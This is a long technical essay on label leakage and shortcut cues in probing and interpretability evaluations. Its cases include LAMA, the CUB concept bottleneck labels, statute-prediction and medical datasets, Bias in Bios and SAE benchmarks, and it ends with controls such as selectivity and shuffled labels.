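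Llama-2's activations contain more information about a place's location than its country. After Barenholtz removed everything from them that a linear model could predict from the country, a new probe could still order places within their countries, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The median error was also lower for Llama-2 (758 km) than for the article vectors (2,448 km).

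Gurnee and Tegmark have some evidence that the model also uses such information. They set the activation of one time-tracking neuron to different values, which changed the model's predictions of the decade in which a song, a film and a book appeared. They tested only three titles, but neither the country objection nor the word vectors explain the result.

### What later tests kept and changed

Recent work still tests models on recorded facts, but it seldom treats one correct completion as proof of knowledge. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) kept the LAMA format but used many different prompts for each fact. It found that models hold more facts than even the best single prompt reveals. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes encoding a fact from knowing it. A model has encoded a fact if it can reproduce it in at least one suitable context. It knows the fact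 only if it answers correctly however the question is phrased, including when the question gives the object and asks for the subject.

Reversing the question is a useful check on whether a model is guessing the most common answer, because guessing "Antarctica" doesn't help it name a particular glacier. Rephrasing helps much less when the subject's name reveals the answer, since "Who makes the Fiat Multipla?" still contains the word "Fiat".

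Researchers who test models for facts about place and time still use linear probes, but they now look harder for simpler explanations. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) argues that words for two times or places occur together at a rate that depends mostly on how far apart those times or places are. This regularity is enough to produce map-like and timeline-like patterns in both word vectors and language models, which would explain why Barenholtz's baseline does so well. The paper also points to cases where language models use such geometry in their computations, so it doesn't dismiss the patterns as useless.

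*Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) masked years, events and people's names in its texts and still recovered a signal of time, though it calls this result preliminary. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) replaced the database with generated descriptions of objects in different positions, so no name could reveal the answer. They also intervened on the activations to test whether the model uses them. Their results support the claim that models can represent spatial layouts, but provide little evidence about whether Llama-2 has a map of the Earth.

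### Is a good guess knowledge?

One can object that inferring an answer from a name is itself knowledge. BERT had to learn from text that Nilsson is a Swedish name and that companies put their own names on their cars. People often rely on such inferences, and someone who only wants to know who makes the Fiat Multipla has no reason to care whether the model inferred the answer from the name.

The objection is sound for handwritten prompts, where any such inference must come from BERT. It doesn't work for the trained prompts, because the random copy of BERT also learned to answer "Antarctica", a pattern that came from the 800 training facts.

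The difference between inference and memory matters when the claim is about a particular person or thing. A model that relies on names will be wrong about people whose names are misleading, like Ceccaldi. The difference also matters to researchers trying to find where a model stores a fact. If they trace how BERT produces "French" for Jean Marais, they may find a general association with the name Jean, and changing it would affect BERT's answers about many other people. They could check by asking BERT about an invented actor with a typical French name. If it answers "French" just as confidently, its answer about Marais is not evidence of a stored fact about him.

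Some tests have the reverse problem, in which memory spoils the result. *Identity or Evidence?* (2026) examined a life-science benchmark that asks for predictions about named pairs whose progress is already recorded in a database of development programmes. Given the names but no scientific evidence, the model made correct predictions for 84.9% of 238 pairs. When it was asked instead what the database records, it was right for 83.6%, and the two sets of answers agreed 93.7% of the time. The number of programmes the model recalled for a pair also rose with the number in the database (rank correlation 0.65), which an understanding of biology would not easily explain. Such recall is label leakage in a test of scientific prediction, although a LAMA score is meant to measure it.

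## Bird attributes recorded by species instead of by photograph

Researchers often test concept bottleneck models on CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011), a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. These models first predict human-readable concepts, such as belly colour, and then predict the species from those concepts alone. In the usual version of CUB, all photographs of a species share one list of attributes. This is a problem for the tests because a model can infer the belly colour from the species without using the belly.

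### How the models work

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the design as two functions:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

The network g turns an image x into one score per concept, and f predicts the species from those scores. A user can read the scores to see why the model chose a species, or correct a score and see whether the prediction changes.

There are three ways to train such a model. In independent training, g learns to predict the attribute labels, and f learns to predict the species from those same labels. Sequential training uses the same g, but f learns from the scores that g produces. Joint training adjusts both at once to reduce a weighted sum of the species error and the attribute error, so it is the only method in which the species error can change what g learns.

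On CUB, the joint model identified 80.1% of the birds, compared with 82.5% for an ordinary network. Its concept predictions were 96.9% accurate on average, which Koh and colleagues took as a sign that the model's concepts matched the true ones. They added in a footnote that a model relying on spurious correlations can also score well if the validation data are skewed.

### The majority vote

CUB's original labels cover 312 attributes of each photograph. Koh and colleagues found them noisy and replaced them with a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets the label "black wings". They kept 112 of the attributes. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) follows the same procedure and drops attributes present in fewer than ten species.

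Consider an invented species with 60 photographs:

| What the photograph shows | Photographs | Label after the vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A white belly | 36 | White belly |
| A branch in front of the belly | 9 | White belly |
| A brown belly, on a young bird | 15 | White belly |

A model that relies on the belly has no evidence to use in nine of the 60 photographs, and its correct answers are marked wrong in fifteen others. A model that recognises the species from its head matches the labels in all 60. These labels contain a coding artefact, because they depend on how the researchers filled in the table as well as on the bird.

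The 112 labels of any photograph are simply the row for its species in a table with 200 rows. A model that recognises the species could therefore have learned the row, and it doesn't even need to recognise every bird. Suppose it identifies 80% of them and otherwise picks a similar species that shares 85% of the attributes. Its concept accuracy is then

0.80 + 0.20 × 0.85 = 0.97

The 85% is hypothetical, but the result is close to what Koh and colleagues reported. We therefore can't tell from a concept accuracy of 97% whether a model used the belly.

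### How often the vote contradicts the photograph

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compared the species labels with the original labels for each photograph. The two agreed on about 82% of the image–attribute pairs. Agreement rose only to about 84% when the comparison was limited to labels the annotator was certain about.

In 64–65% of the disagreements, the annotator had recorded an attribute that the species list lacks, such as the brown bellies of the young birds in the example. In the remaining third or so, the list includes an attribute that the annotator did not record. Hidden parts fall in this smaller group, so they were not the main cause of the disagreements.

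Saralajew and colleagues argue that a model that follows the evidence in each photograph would agree with the species labels only about 82% of the time, so a much higher score must come from recognising the species. This is slightly too strict, because some disagreements are annotators' mistakes, and a model that saw the bird correctly would agree with the species label there. But a model could reach 97% this way only if about five sixths of the disagreements were mistakes.

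### Which parts of the image the models use

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) used saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influence an output. The maps came mainly from Integrated Gradients, which adds up an output's sensitivity to each pixel as the image gradually replaces a neutral one. In the paper's examples from CUB, the map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the map for "leg colour" missed the leg. This happened with both joint and independent training. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) found that the bird's eye was often important to unrelated concepts, and that a model could predict the length of a bill that was not visible.

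These are examples rather than measurements, and Margeloiu and colleagues acknowledge that existing saliency methods may not suit these models. Covering part of the image is a more direct test. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024), Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues blacked out either the part that a concept describes or an unrelated part, and measured the average change in the concept's score (from 0 to 1).

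| Images | Change after covering the relevant part | Change after covering an unrelated part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drawn squares and triangles | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| COCO, photographs of everyday scenes | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| CUB | 0.113 | 0.107 |

On CUB, it made little difference to the model's predictions which part of the bird was covered. In one example, a model still predicted the tail colour when the tail was covered. The drawn shapes appeared independently of one another, so the model could not infer one from another and depended mainly on the relevant shape.

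Species labels can't be the only cause of such failures, however. On the drawn shapes, Raman and colleagues could still change a concept's score by at least 0.4 on average by searching for the most damaging changes to the rest of the image. This test is much harsher than covering a part, because the altered images may not resemble anything in the training data.

Saralajew and colleagues tested the effect of the labels directly. They built a network that computes each concept score from a single 33 × 33 pixel patch of a 224 × 224 image, so they could see which patch produced the score. They trained it once on attributes recorded by species and once on attributes recorded by photograph, and counted how often the patch lay within about 34 pixels of the right body part.

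| Body part | Trained on species labels | Trained on per-photograph labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Head and bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With species labels, the network mostly used the head, even for concepts about other parts of the bird. The head is very informative about the species, so it predicts all the attributes recorded for that species. Per-photograph labels reduced this reliance on the head, but the network was still not good at finding tails and legs, which are small and often near the edge of the bird. The test included only attributes that were present and that the network had predicted correctly.

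### Attributes that occur together

A model can also learn to rely on the wrong evidence when every label is true and every part is visible. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, showed this with pictures of three playing cards. The concepts were the individual cards and the class was the type of poker hand. In two datasets the cards varied within each type of hand, but in a third each type always had the same three cards. Every straight flush, for example, was the two, three and four of hearts.

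When the cards varied, most concepts had 70–80% of their positive saliency on the correct card. When the cards were fixed, the saliency for most concepts was in the wrong place. The main exceptions were the four of clubs and the four of spades, which each appeared in more than one type of hand. Yet concept accuracy was highest in the fixed dataset, at 99.99%, against 99.91% and 99.93% in the others. If three cards always appear together, any one of them predicts the other two perfectly, so the model can predict all three labels without learning to tell the cards apart.

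Raman and colleagues express the same idea as a bound. Suppose a model knows some concepts perfectly, and s of their values are clues to another concept. Each clue is present in at least a share β of images and, when present, gives the wrong answer at most a share α of the time. A predictor that uses only these clues can then achieve

error ≤ α + (1 − β)ˢ

With ten clues, α = 0.05 and β = 0.3, the error is below 8% even though the predictor never uses the part in question. The second term, the chance that no clue is present, is calculated as if the clues were independent. Bird attributes often aren't independent, so the real error could be higher. But species labels make the clues unusually reliable. If the other 111 attributes identify the species, they also determine the belly colour without error.

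### Species information in the labels and in the scores

Each species has its own list of labels, so even a model that gave only yes-or-no answers and matched every label would reveal the species. Soft scores, which can take any value between 0 and 1, cause a second kind of leakage. A model might give one species 0.83 for "white belly" and another 0.87. Both mean yes, but f can use the difference to tell the species apart.

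Margeloiu and colleagues found the second kind in models that grade arthritis from knee X-rays, where the concept labels describe the individual X-ray. They trained each model with only one of the ten concepts. The joint models' typical error was 0.44 to 0.50 grades, depending on the concept, compared with 0.59 to 0.80 for a predictor given the concept's true value. The joint models' scores must therefore have contained information beyond the concept. Sequential models, whose concept scores were never trained on the grade, had errors of 0.56 to 0.76, much closer to those of the predictor given the true values.

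The bird results suggest that the saliency maps were misplaced because of the labels, not because g learned from the species error. The independent model's g never learned from that error, but its saliency maps were as misplaced as the joint model's.

An experiment by Saralajew and colleagues makes it possible to separate the two kinds by rounding. They trained classifiers to identify the species from a model's concept scores, then from the same scores rounded to yes or no. One model was a concept embedding model, which gives each concept a score and a list of numbers, and predicts the species from the lists.

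| Model and labels | Model's own species accuracy | Accuracy from soft scores | Accuracy from yes-or-no scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint bottleneck, species labels | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| Joint bottleneck, per-photograph labels | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| Concept embedding, species labels | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| Concept embedding, per-photograph labels | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |

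With species labels, rounding the scores to yes or no barely reduced accuracy, so nearly all the species information was in the rounded answers. With per-photograph labels, rounding lowered the two models' accuracy by 5 and 13 points, and this loss shows how much of their accuracy depended on soft scores. The best classifier given the annotators' yes-or-no answers for each photograph identified only 37.5% of the birds, though a good model might do better by avoiding some of the annotators' mistakes.

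The concept embedding model can also base its predictions on information that its concept scores don't capture. When Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part of the bird that a concept describes, the concept's score fell by only 0.034 on average, but the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases, and a user could not tell why from the scores.

### Measuring the extra information

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage with mutual information, I, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Their concepts-task leakage score for concept i is

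CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

where ĉᵢ is the predicted concept, cᵢ its label, y the class and H(y) the uncertainty about the class. The score is positive if the prediction reveals more about the class than the label does. A second score, for interconcept leakage, measures in the same way how much more the predicted concepts reveal about one another than the labels do.

They tested the scores on three synthetic datasets, each with weakly and strongly related concepts. Concepts-task leakage correlated with the accuracy that models lost when true concept values replaced predicted ones (0.54 to 0.84, the lowest just short of significance). Ordinary accuracy did not always reveal the leakage. Two models of coloured 3D shapes both had 100% accuracy on concepts and classes, but when given the true concept values, one stayed at 100% class accuracy and the other fell to 33%. Both leakage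 scores were higher for the second model.

However, these scores can't detect species information in the labels, because they subtract it. Suppose half of the 200 species have a white belly and each species has the same number of photographs. The species-level label for "white belly" then gives 1 bit of information about the species, out of log₂ 200 = 7.64 bits. If a model identifies the species from the head and fills in the belly colour, its prediction also gives 1 bit, so its leakage score is 0.

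If the per-photograph labels differ from the species value 18% of the time, equally often in each direction, they give only 0.32 bits, and the same model scores (1 − 0.32) / 7.64 = 0.09. Even this score would not prove that the model ignored the belly, because a model that used the belly correctly would also score 0.09 if all the differences were annotators' mistakes.

Parisini and colleagues say that independently trained models with yes-or-no concepts have no leakage by definition. This is true only of the second kind of leakage. Saralajew and colleagues point out that a list of yes-or-no labels can still identify a species if every bird of that species has the same labels.

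### The case for voting, and the alternatives

The majority vote removes real errors. A single online worker labelled each photograph, and some recorded body and tail attributes for photographs that show only the head. If workers made independent mistakes 30% of the time, a vote over 60 photographs would be wrong about once in a thousand times. But the vote can't correct mistakes that most workers share, and it erases real differences between males, females and young birds of the same species. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that voting improves overall performance but can harm fairness.

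The species lists are also a reasonable guide to individual photographs. In tests by Saralajew and colleagues, the two models in the table above matched about 81% of the per-photograph labels when trained on species labels, and 80% when trained on per-photograph labels. But if most attributes are absent, a model can reach 80% largely by answering "absent". That may have happened here, since the AUC of the models trained on per-photograph labels was only 0.64 to 0.67.

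Voting is therefore defensible for classifying birds by the typical features of their species, but it is a poor choice for showing that a score reflects what is visible in a photograph.

CUB's annotators rated their certainty about each attribute from 1 (not visible) to 4 (definite), so researchers can make the test stricter by leaving hidden parts out of training and scoring. Guessing the colour of a hidden belly would then not improve a model's score. Saralajew and colleagues used a less strict version, which gave attributes rated 1 a tenth of the weight of definite ones.

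Per-photograph labels can make the second kind of leakage worse because they carry less information about the species, so a model has more to gain from other information. The gap between the concept embedding model's own species accuracy and the accuracy from its soft scores was 7 points with species labels and 15 with per-photograph labels. Parisini and colleagues similarly found that removing about a third of the concepts from their synthetic datasets increased leakage in eight of nine comparisons.

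Species-level labels remain in use. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses the same 112 CUB attributes and Animals with Attributes 2, a set of 37,322 images in which all members of an animal class share their attributes. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) instead labels up to 1,000 individual images per concept as "present" or "absent", marks the rest "not annotated", and trains only on the known labels. An image is "not annotated" when it has no label for the concept, whether or not the part is visible, so a bird with a hidden white belly could still be labelled "absent".

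## Texts that state their own label: court cases, biographies and public test collections

In the bird photographs, a model had to recognise the species before it could fill in the other attributes. The task is even easier when a text contains the label itself, as in hospital notes that include the diagnosis. Labels also appear in the text of court cases, online biographies and other public collections, some of which researchers use to test sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

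### Statute numbers in court cases

A statute prediction system reads a description of a case and predicts which sections of the law apply. In *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*, Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues (2025) tested systems that also explain their predictions, using two datasets. ILSI has about 66,000 cases from India's Supreme Court and High Courts, and its labels are the 100 most frequently used sections of the Indian Penal Code. ECtHR_B has 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, and its labels are ten articles of the European Convention on Human Rights that a state may have violated.

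When Pawar and colleagues read some of the cases, they found that the descriptions named the very statutes that the system had to predict. They print passages from three of them:

| Case | Statutes named in the passages | Correct labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| India, a complaint of cruelty to a wife | Sections 324, 498A, 506B | Sections 324, 406, 498A |
| India, a claim for unpaid salary and pension | Sections 34, 302, 452 | Sections 34, 302, 452 |
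| Europe, a complaint about access to registered partnerships | Articles 8, 14 | Articles 3, 8, 14 |

A program that copied these numbers would find seven of the nine correct labels and add one incorrect label. But Pawar and colleagues chose the cases to illustrate the problem and did not count how many other cases have it. They attribute the problem to both datasets being built automatically.

They argue that a description of a new case, which no court has discussed yet, would contain only facts. That is slightly too strong, because the section numbers in the first Indian case come from a police report. These numbers are a leak if the system is supposed to help before the police register an offence, but not if a lawyer uses the system afterwards.

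The pension case has a second fault. The man was suing for his pay, but the three sections, including 302 (murder), come from an earlier arrest. The labels therefore seem to record the sections the document cites rather than those the dispute is about. Removing the section numbers from the text would not correct this coding artefact.

The leak also matters for explanations. The main system in the study, AoS, gives each sentence an attention weight for each statute and presents the sentences with the highest weights as its explanation. If the section numbers stayed in the text, the top sentence for section 498A could be the one reporting that the police had registered an offence under that section. That explanation might be faithful to the model, but it wouldn't show a lawyer which facts matter.

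### What masking the numbers removes and leaves

Pawar and colleagues replaced every number in the case descriptions with a fixed character. They considered masking only the statute numbers, but courts write these in so many ways that any rule for finding them would miss some. Masking every number also removes dates and sums of money, which they say rarely matter for this task.

Some of the lost numbers matter. In one of their examples, a man shared a cell of 8.7 square metres with five other detainees, and the question is whether this was inhuman treatment. Without the 8.7, the overcrowding is harder to recognise.

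Masking also leaves clues behind. The European case in the table mentions "the prohibition of discrimination pursuant to Article 14", which still contains the article's title after the number is masked. A phrase such as "Sections #, # and #" still shows that several sections apply. If the program masks only digits, "498A" keeps its final letter, which most sections don't have. Pawar and colleagues say that their method lets no label information through, but this can be true only of the numbers, at most.

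Pawar and colleagues don't measure how much the leak affects scores. Their ablation tests, which change one part of the system at a time, cover two other design choices. With masking, AoS had a macro-F1 of 0.355 on ILSI and 0.763 on ECtHR_B, while the best competing models had 0.389 and 0.781. Pawar and colleagues point out that the competitors may have had access to the statute numbers. The competitors may also be better models. Measuring the leak's effect would require training the same model twice, once with the statute numbers and once without.

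### Counting label names in medical texts

In *Evaluation of Language Models in the Medical Context Under Resource-Constrained Settings*, Posada, Rueckert and colleagues (2024) measured label leakage in one of their datasets, which has 2,074 medical transcriptions with 29 labels, mostly specialties. They counted how often a text with a given label contained the label's name.

The highest rate was 62.5%, for Autopsy, followed by Rheumatology (40.0%), Speech and Language (33.3%) and Surgery (29.5%). For most labels the rate was minimal, and for eleven it was zero. These percentages can mislead because the labels cover very different numbers of texts. Only 0.38% of the texts, about eight, have the Autopsy label, so 62.5% is about five texts. More than half of the collection has the Surgery label, so 29.5% is about 320 texts.

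The zeros are also weak evidence that those labels don't leak. Ten of the eleven labels with no measured leakage have compound names, such as "Cardiovascular or Pulmonary" and "Obstetrics or Gynecology". If the search matched only the whole name, as seems likely from the zeros, it would have missed a note containing just "cardiovascular". "Speech and Language" is also a compound name, but people do write that phrase.

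Leakage was much more common in the other dataset, 718 passages from chest X-ray reports with eight possible findings. More than 90% of the passages labelled consolidation, oedema or pneumothorax contained their own label. The best model that Posada and colleagues tested chose the right finding for 81.7% of the passages without any training on them. This score is a fair measure of reading reports but weak evidence of medical knowledge. Matching words would not always work, though, because 24% of the pneumonia passages also contain the word "consolidation".

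### Biographies without their first sentence

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) built *Bias in Bios*, a dataset of online biographies, to study gender bias in programs that classify people by occupation. They searched a large archive of web pages for lines that begin with a name followed by "is a" and a job title. They used the job title as the label, removed the sentence containing it because it stated the label, and used the rest of the biography as the input. The dataset contains 397,340 biographies in 28 occupations.

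Their invented example is Nancy Lee, a registered nurse. After the first sentence is removed, the text still says that she graduated from Lehigh University and has experience in "weight loss surgery, patient support, education, and diabetes". These details are fair clues to her occupation, but the word "she" makes "nurse" more likely only because most nurses are women.

The biographies may also still state the occupation. De-Arteaga and colleagues don't describe any step that would delete a later sentence such as "Nancy became a nurse in 1998". They don't report how often biographies repeat the job title, so the size of this leak is unknown.

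They did test what remains after removing gender. They deleted each person's first name and eleven words such as "she", "his" and "mr", then compared how often a classifier recognised women and men in the same occupation:

gap = P(correct | woman in the occupation) − P(correct | man in the occupation)

The correlation between the gap and the share of women in the occupation was 0.82 to 0.86 for the three classifiers before the deletion, and still 0.71 to 0.74 afterwards. De-Arteaga and colleagues compare the deletion to the curtain at a blind orchestra audition, where the jury can still hear the candidates' shoes.

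### How the biographies became a test for sparse autoencoders

This mixture of clues made the dataset attractive to interpretability researchers, who could test whether they could remove gender as a known false clue. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) introduced a method called SHIFT to do this. The researchers first train a classifier on biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so a classifier that detects only gender gets them all right. A person then looks at the SAE features the classifier depends on and switches off those that seem irrelevant to the profession.

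The final test uses equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, so a classifier that detects only gender gets the profession right half the time. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports that SHIFT's accuracy was 88.5% for profession and 54.0% for gender. A gender accuracy of 50% would mean that the classifier's answers no longer depended on gender.

*SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, replaces the person with a calculation. It trains a probe to predict gender, switches off the features that contribute most to that probe, and scores the SAE by

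(A_after − A_before) / (A_best − A_before)

where A_before and A_after are the classifier's accuracies for profession before and after the change, and A_best is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on profession. If switching off the features raises accuracy from 60% to 75%, and the best probe reaches 90%, the score is 0.5.

The score depends on how strongly the first classifier relied on gender. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) found that this reliance varied with the language model and the classifier's training settings. With one setting on Gemma-2-2B, the classifier's accuracy for gender was below 55%, so there was little bias to remove.

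If some biographies still name the occupation, the test can show that switching off features reduced the effect of gender, but not that the remaining features represent a profession, because a feature that detects the word "nurse" would give the same result. The dataset is still in use. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the experiment with professors and nurses, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) lists two other SAEBench tests that use the biographies.

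### 113 datasets and a comparison with ordinary probes

A result from one dataset may not hold on others, so *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* compared SAE probes with ordinary ones on 113 datasets, mostly using the model Gemma-2-9B. The SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features whose averages differed most between the two classes. The baselines were five standard classifiers trained on the raw activations. All the probes used only the activations at the last token of each text.

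The researchers tested whether adding SAE probes to a set of baseline methods improved results. For each dataset, they chose the method with the highest validation AUC and recorded its test AUC. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUC fell slightly. SAE probes also gave no overall advantage when training data were scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong. On eight datasets where the test texts differed from the training texts, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

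One of those eight tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A single feature detected it almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French. The feature was tied to the English words, which is a risk with any dataset whose texts state their labels.

The choice of baseline also mattered. An earlier report had found a small advantage for SAE probes that used all the tokens in a text. When the researchers gave SAE probes this advantage but kept the baseline at the last token, the SAE probes won 19.6% of the comparisons, up from 2.2%. When they let the baseline combine tokens too, the figure fell to 8.7%. (The percentages match 9, 1 and 4 wins out of 46, although the paper gives the number of datasets as 60.)

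### Faults that the features exposed

Even if SAE features don't improve a probe, a person can inspect them to find out what the probe relies on. Researchers who did this found faults in several datasets.

The clearest case was a task of distinguishing human writing from ChatGPT's. One feature had an AUC of 0.82 but was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The researchers then checked the last token of each text and found that ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop, and human texts more often in a space. Since the probes used only the last token, they could do well without detecting anything about the writing.

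Another feature, which appeared to measure length, had an AUC of about 0.99 on each of three tasks of deciding whether a news article belongs to a particular topic. The comparison texts probably differed in length because of how the tasks were assembled. The topics themselves can't explain the result, because if each task compared one topic with all the others, a single number could rank one topic highest and another lowest, but it could not separate a third from both.

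The third case concerned wrong labels. CoLA is a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature was active on ungrammatical text, including sentences that CoLA labels as grammatical, such as "He will can go". The researchers asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority disagreed with CoLA on 25%. Native speakers who checked the collection for its original publication disagreed on 13%.

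Some of the supposed errors in the 25% are probably mistakes by the language models. For example, one of the feature's five strongest disagreements is "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did", which is normal, if old-fashioned, English.

The paper also reports that the single feature did much better than logistic regression on the sentences where the vote contradicted CoLA. But CoLA's label counts as wrong on those sentences by definition, so a classifier does better there the less closely it follows CoLA. The feature and logistic regression had about the same accuracy overall, so the feature must have done worse on the other sentences.

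### Did simpler methods find the same faults?

Ordinary logistic regression also revealed two of the three faults. When the researchers ran the regression for the ChatGPT task on 2.8 million tokens of other text, it also responded most strongly to punctuation. For CoLA, its strongest disagreements with the labels included "In front of them happen" and one sentence that the SAE feature also picked out. The paper reports no such check for length, but counting the words in each text would be enough to reveal that fault.

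In both cases, however, the researchers noticed the problem by using the SAE and tried the simpler method afterwards, when they knew what to look for. They also suggest that an SAE can separate several clues that an ordinary probe would combine into one score, and that descriptions of many features are already available online.

Those descriptions were a poor guide here. The punctuation feature's description was "statistical or numerical data and measurements", and the length feature's description mentioned mathematical and programming notation. The researchers found the faults by examining the texts that activated the features, which anyone can also do with an ordinary probe.

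### How to check a dataset for stated labels

1. Search every text for its label. Include synonyms, abbreviations, code numbers and the separate parts of compound names. Report the number of texts as well as the percentage for each label, and read some of the texts without a match to see what the search missed.

2. Mask the names of all the labels in all the texts. If a program masks only the correct label in each text, the position of the mask gives the answer away. Where a narrow rule would miss many cases, as with statute numbers, try a broad one as well and check what useful information it removes.

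3. Train the probe again on the masked texts and test it on masked texts. (Testing the old probe on masked texts answers a different question, namely how much that probe relied on the names.) Do the same with a classifier that sees only words or short phrases. A lower score may mean that the label names were doing the work, or that masking damaged the texts, so mask the same number of randomly chosen words for comparison.

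4. Look at what the new probe relies on most, using the largest weights of a word-based classifier, the texts with the highest scores or the most active SAE features. Then test each suspicious clue directly. For the ChatGPT task, one could add a full stop to the human texts and see whether the probe changes its answer. If a clue is one that the intended task would not supply, remove it and train again. "Weight loss surgery" in a nurse's biography can stay.

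## Controls that separate what the model holds from what the labels give away

Masking label names removes only the clues someone thought to look for, but controls can reveal a problem before anyone has identified the clue. In a control, the researcher repeats the test with one component changed, such as the labels, the model or the classifier's input, and checks how the score changes. No single control is enough, because a probe that relies entirely on leaked labels can pass several of them.

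### Control tasks and selectivity

A flexible probe can learn a task by itself, provided the activations tell it which word or patient it is looking at. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this ability using deliberately meaningless labels. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each distinct word one of 45 tags at random, and the word kept that tag wherever it appeared. Grammar is no help with such labels, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. They defined

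selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

and tested several probes on ELMo, an early language model.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One much smaller hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with the large hidden layer scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real tags (97.3% against 97.2%) and 21.6 points higher on the random ones. Its score on the real tags is weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's, because it could have memorised far more of the answers.

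The method is still in use; *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies it to part-of-speech tags. For hospital notes, a researcher could give all of each patient's notes the same random label. If the same patients appear in the training and test data, a probe can beat chance by recognising them, so the control detects this overlap.

Comparing a probe's performance on real and random labels does not reveal whether the text states the label. If every sepsis note contains the word "sepsis", a probe will do very well on the real labels and badly on random ones, which gives it high selectivity. Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the property, but this is too strong, because the representation may encode only the word for it.

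Low selectivity is also hard to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the study, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes this to activations, which can contain what the control task needs, so the probe isn't solely responsible for the score. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language. In a control task, "love" is always a noun or always a verb, and the best strategy is pure memorisation.

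### Shuffled labels

A full shuffle randomly reassigns the real labels, one per case. A probe retrained on the shuffled labels should score an AUC of about 0.5 on the test data. If it does better, something is wrong with the procedure.

The usual mistake is to choose a feature and score it on the same cases. With 50 patients who have a code, 50 who don't, and 3,072 features unrelated to the code, the AUC of any one feature will typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.06, but the best will reach about 0.70 by chance if the features vary independently. Repeating the selection and scoring with shuffled labels also gives about 0.70, which reveals the mistake. This control can't detect a leak, because shuffling breaks the link between the label and its name along with every other link.

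*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used a more informative shuffle. Its probes used a model's internal states at different positions in its written reasoning to predict whether patching a state (copying it into another run) would succeed. Patching succeeded more often at early positions, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The study therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position and retrained the probes. Shuffling lowered average AUC by 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, and all 50 probes did worse, so the original probes must have detected more than position.

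The same method works for hospitals. In the earlier invented example, half the patients at each hospital were ill, but Hospital A coded 80% of its true cases and Hospital B only 20%. Shuffling the codes within each hospital preserves its share of coded patients but removes any link between the codes and the disease. The table shows the best AUC a probe can achieve, depending on what information the activations contain.

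| The activations reveal | Real codes | Codes shuffled within each hospital | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The hospital only | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| The disease only | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Both | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.23 |

A difference of zero correctly identifies the probe that uses only the hospital. But the difference doesn't measure how much the activations reveal about the disease, since the last two rows have different values even though their activations reveal it equally well. A better comparison ranks coded patients only against uncoded patients at the same hospital. The AUC is then 0.92 at Hospital A and 0.78 at Hospital B for both of those rows, and 0.50 at each hospital for the hospital-only probe.

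### Models with random weights

Another control keeps the labels and the probe but replaces the trained model with a copy with random weights. If the probe does as well on the copy, its score is not evidence that the model learned anything relevant in training.

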